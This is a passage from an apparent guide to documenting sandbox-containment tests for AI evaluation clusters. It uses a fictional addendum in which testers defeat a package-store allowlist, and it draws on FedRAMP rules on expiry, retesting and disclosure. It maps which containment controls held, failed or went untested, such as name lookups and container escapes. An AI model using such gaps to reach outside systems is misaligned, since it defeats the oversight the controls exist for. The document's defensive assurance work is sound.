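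Every OSCAL results file must refer to an assessment plan. An AI developer may not have one, but writing one is worthwhile because it can hold the expected results, with a date that shows the testers wrote them before running the tests.

### A model addendum

The fictional addendum below covers six controls on 40 hosts. Example Labs and Sample Security do not exist, and nobody ran these tests.

| Part | Fictional entry |
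|---|---|
| Document | Addendum 1, published 19 June 2026, with evidence up to 12 June |
| Report affected | Example Labs' *Risk Report*, version 1.0, 12 March 2026, section 4.2 |
| Sentence affected | "Code in our evaluation containers cannot reach the internet." |
| Systems | All 40 hosts of evaluation cluster A, from 1 to 12 June. Of these, 31 ran node image `sha256:7c1e…a90b` and nine ran `sha256:d204…66fe` |
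| Testers | Two engineers from Example Labs' security team, who do not run the cluster, did the audit and the probes. Two testers from Sample Security, a firm that Example Labs paid, did a ten-day adversarial test of outgoing connections. Example Labs set the scope |

| Control and claim | Evidence and expected result | Actual result | Comparison run | Result | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
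| 1. Network policy: evaluation pods cannot connect directly to outside servers over IPv4 | Live probe by TCP, UDP and ping, then adversarial test. Nothing should reach the testers' server | Nothing arrived from any of the 40 hosts | A pod outside the policy reached the server from every host | **Withstood adversarial testing** | Probe 12 July, adversarial test 12 December |
| 2. Approved list: the package store fetches only approved packages | Audit, then adversarial test. The store should refuse any other file | The list was loaded, but on 9 June the store fetched a file from the testers' server | Not needed, because the attempt succeeded | **Defeated** | When a retest passes |
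| 3. Hop limit and required token: containers cannot get data or credentials from the metadata service | Live probe. The request for a token should time out, and a request for data without a token should get error 401 | Both requests failed in the expected way on all 40 hosts | A container on a spare host with both settings relaxed got a token, and also got data without one | **Blocked in a live probe** | 12 July |
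| 4. Registry allowlist: only images from the company's registry can start | Live probe by dry run, then the same test on a copy with the policy engine stopped. The cluster should refuse a look-alike image | Both refused it | An exempt test namespace accepted it | **Blocked in a live probe** | 12 July |
| 5. SSH setting: hosts refuse password logins | Live probe with a correct password. Every host should refuse it | 38 hosts refused it and two accepted it | A spare host accepted it | **Blocked in a live probe** on 38 hosts, **absent** on two | 12 July |
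| 6. Alert: the engineer on duty learns within ten minutes that a pod is repeatedly trying blocked addresses | Configuration audit. The rule should be on, and logs should arrive from every host | The rule was on, and logs arrived from all 40 hosts | None | **Configured but untested** | 12 July |

| Part | Fictional entry |
|---|---|
| Exceptions | Two hosts accept SSH passwords until 30 June, for a storage migration that the head of security approved |
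| Not tested | Name lookups, because Example Labs was replacing its name server. Escapes from a container to its host. The alert, because Example Labs muted it during the tests |
| Remedies | The platform team disconnected the package store on 9 June and will replace it with a read-only copy of approved packages by 30 June. The security operations team will test the alert by 26 June. The network team will test name lookups by 10 July. The storage team will turn off password login on the last two hosts by 30 June |
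| Earlier use of the fault | The store's logs contain no other request of this kind since 2 February. Example Labs has no earlier logs |
| Withheld | The request that defeated the package store, because other organisations use the same software and its maker has not released a fix. Example Labs will publish it after the fix, or on 17 September at the latest. Also the names of the two hosts that accept passwords, until the exception ends. An outside reviewer has read the full record |
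| Evidence | One archive, `sha256:19be…f3c7`, which Example Labs will keep until June 2031 |
| Effect on the report | The sentence was false on 9 June. Example Labs narrows it to: "On the 40 hosts of cluster A, evaluation containers cannot connect directly to outside servers over IPv4." It also suspends the report's conclusion that a model under evaluation is unlikely to reach outside systems, until the package store and name lookups have passed live probes |

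The addendum gives no overall score. Two of the six controls blocked every live probe and a third withstood skilled testers, but the sentence in the report was still false. A headline such as "five of six controls passed" would have hidden that and counted an untested alert as a pass.

Whenever testers defeat a control, the addendum needs the entry on earlier use in addition to the eight standard parts. Its wording is cautious because a lack of log entries means little unless the log would have recorded the request. Here the testers can check whether it would have by looking for their own request of 9 June, which should be in the log.

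The muted alert is also a realistic gap. The probes and the adversarial test must have produced hundreds of refused connections, which would have tested the alert without extra work if Example Labs had left it on.

### Withholding details

FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) has a disclosure rule that also works for addenda. A provider must not irresponsibly disclose specific details that would likely lead to exploitation, but it must give affected parties enough information to make decisions about risk. FedRAMP can still require sensitive details for a review or an investigation.

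For each detail, the writer can ask what an attacker could do with it and what a reader would misjudge without it. The request that defeated Example Labs' package store is directly useful to an attacker, and most readers don't need it. The fact that the store fetched an outside file gives an attacker a hint, but without it a reader would go on believing a false claim. The company has disconnected the store by the time the addendum appears, so the hint would be little help in attacking cluster A.

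Some details need to be less specific in the public text. For example, the developer can disclose that two hosts accept passwords without naming the hosts. Anyone can match the digest of a public image and learn which version a host runs, though the digest of a private image reveals nothing useful to someone who has no copy. A developer that runs public images with known flaws may want to print only part of each digest and give reviewers the rest.

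The addendum should mark each gap where it occurs and state the reason for it, the date when the developer will fill it, and who has seen the missing text. Readers of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* can learn that six of ten controls have redacted caveats, but not which six, so they have to discount all ten. Marking the six would have revealed very little to an attacker. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to justify some redactions.

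If publishing even the fact of a failure would help an attacker, the fault is still exploitable, and the developer should block the attack route before publishing. A delay of days or weeks may be reasonable, but the addendum should then give both the discovery and publication dates.

### Keeping the raw evidence

The archive should contain the full records of the audits and probes, the test plan, and the logs from the testers' server. The testers should remove working credentials before storing the archive, then compute its digest and print the digest in the addendum, as Example Labs does. A reviewer can later use the digest to confirm that the archive hasn't changed since publication, although a match doesn't show that the archive was complete or accurate.

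Keeping original logs matters more now that AI agents do much of the reading. FedRAMP (2026) states in its definitions that the output of a generative model is not a factual record of a system's state. A model can help a reviewer find the relevant lines in a large log, but the archive has to contain the original lines.

Static files also have limits as evidence. Under the pilot's rules, assessors were not to rely on screenshots or configuration dumps, except when judging the process that produces them. FedRAMP's current rules require assessors to review the actual measures at a technical level. The best equivalent for an addendum is to let the reviewer pick a few hosts and watch the testers repeat the probe on them. This takes perhaps an hour and catches faults that archived files can't reveal, such as a script that always prints "blocked".

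### Expiry and retest triggers

Every result needs an expiry date because deployed systems drift. At Example Labs, live probe results expire after 30 days. If, as assumed earlier, there is a 2% chance each week that a change breaks a control unnoticed, confidence falls from 97% to about 89% in that time. A developer that wants to stay above 95% would have to repeat the probes weekly. Adversarial tests cost far more, so six months is a more practical limit for their results, provided the cheaper probes continue in between.

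An expired result reverts to "configured but untested" if a current audit still finds the setting. A "defeated" result should never expire by itself, since a fault doesn't go away with time. Similarly, FedRAMP's older type of certification requires the next independent assessment to include any control with a negative finding.

Some changes should end a result before its date:

| Change | Results that lapse | What to repeat |
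|---|---|---|
| New kernel | Limits on system calls, packet filtering and container isolation | Live probes on one host of each type, then on the rest |
| New network plugin, or a new version of it | Every claim about network traffic | All network probes with comparison runs, including one on the oldest pods |
| New or changed shared service within the containers' reach | The claim that no route leads outside | Probes of that service, and an adversarial test if it has its own outside connection |
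| More capable class of model | "Withstood adversarial testing", for any control meant to contain the model | The adversarial test, with the new model as one of the attackers |

FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts changes in a similar way, to decide when providers must tell their customers. A migration to Kubernetes is normally a "transformative" change, which requires notice 30 business days before it starts. Adding a model to an AI service that customers already use can be "adaptive", which requires notice within ten business days after the change is finished. Routine patching and updates to firewall rules require no notice.

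Those categories suit customers, who would otherwise receive too many notices about patches, but they are too loose for deciding when to retest a sandbox. One edited firewall rule can open a route out of every evaluation container, so a developer should rerun the relevant probe after any change to the rules, however routine, and announce only changes in the results.

People forget triggers, so software should apply them where it can. If a host's image digest no longer matches one in the addendum, a script can mark that host's results as lapsed the same day, which is a practical reason to record digests. A digest won't reveal a change to the package store or the arrival of a stronger model, so a named person has to be responsible for those two triggers.

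### How one addendum supersedes another

A later addendum should replace individual results, not the whole earlier document. The next one from Example Labs might read:

> **Addendum 2 (fictional), 3 July 2026.** This addendum supersedes results 2, 5 and 6 of Addendum 1. Result 2 (package store) was "defeated" and is now "blocked in a live probe", after the new store refused the testers' request from all 40 hosts on 30 June. Result 5 (SSH) is now "blocked in a live probe" on all 40 hosts. Result 6 (alert) was "configured but untested" and is now "defeated", because the alert took 41 minutes and the limit is ten. Results 1, 3 and 4 stand until they expire. Name lookups are still untested, so the report's conclusion remains suspended.

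Printing the old result beside the new one lets readers see how the result has changed. Addendum 1 should stay online, unedited except for a notice at the top that links to Addendum 2. After a few addenda, the developer should also keep a one-page table of current results.

OSCAL requires a file to get a new identifier and modification time whenever its content changes, so a program can detect that its copy is old. Neither value shows what changed, so the written account of superseded results is still necessary.

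Remedies need the same discipline, because their due dates can slip unnoticed from one addendum to the next. FedRAMP requires providers to classify a vulnerability as "accepted", and explain why, if they have not fully mitigated or removed it within 192 days of evaluating it. A developer could set a shorter limit for faults in a sandbox. After that limit, the addendum should say that the developer has chosen to accept the fault instead of describing the repair as pending.

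### Recurring validation in FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP 20x shows what an addendum looks like when checking is continuous. It is the newer of FedRAMP's two types of certification and relies mainly on measured outcomes, whereas the older type, Rev5, relies mainly on documented plans. According to FedRAMP (2026), the second phase of the 20x pilot ran from 18 November 2025 to the end of March 2026 and drew 14 qualifying submissions. That is too few to show whether frequent validation prevents breaches, but it suggests that some providers can validate their controls frequently.

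FedRAMP certifications range from Class A to Class D, in order of increasing assurance. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) requires 20x providers to verify and validate their machines and software at least every seven days in Class B and every three days in Class C. For parts that don't run on computers, such as procedures, the limit is three months. The rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. Under Rev5, the strictest limit for machines is a month.

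The results go into a record that the provider keeps up to date. FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) requires separate entries for verification, validation, independent verification and independent validation, along with the provider's replies to the assessor's comments. Separate entries make a missing validation easy to spot, while a single entry marked "verified" would hide it. The record also includes a version, the time of the last update and its source. Class C providers must include up to a year of daily measurements. For Class B, an October 2026 revision to the FedRAMP document changed historical measurements from a requirement to a recommendation.

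Frequent audits can still miss a control that doesn't work. FedRAMP 20x measures providers against short statements of what a secure service does. The statement on network traffic in *Key Security Indicators* (2026) calls only for regular review that systems are "appropriately configured" to limit traffic. On its own, it would let a provider audit the same unenforced network policy every three days for years. The separate rule on validation closes most of this gap by requiring evidence that the control works. FedRAMP's example of such evidence is a count of blocked and unblocked traffic, which may still miss traffic that goes around the firewall. A live probe with a comparison run would be stronger evidence.

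Two of the 20x rules are worth copying for any AI developer. Under the first, an out-of-date statement about a control counts as a vulnerability that the provider has to find and fix like any other. An example would be a safety report that still contains the claim "cannot reach the internet" after testers have found a route. Under the second, a failure in the checking process also counts. If the nightly probe on the evaluation cluster crashes and returns nothing for a week, the developer should open a finding with an owner and a due date, even though no control is known to have failed.
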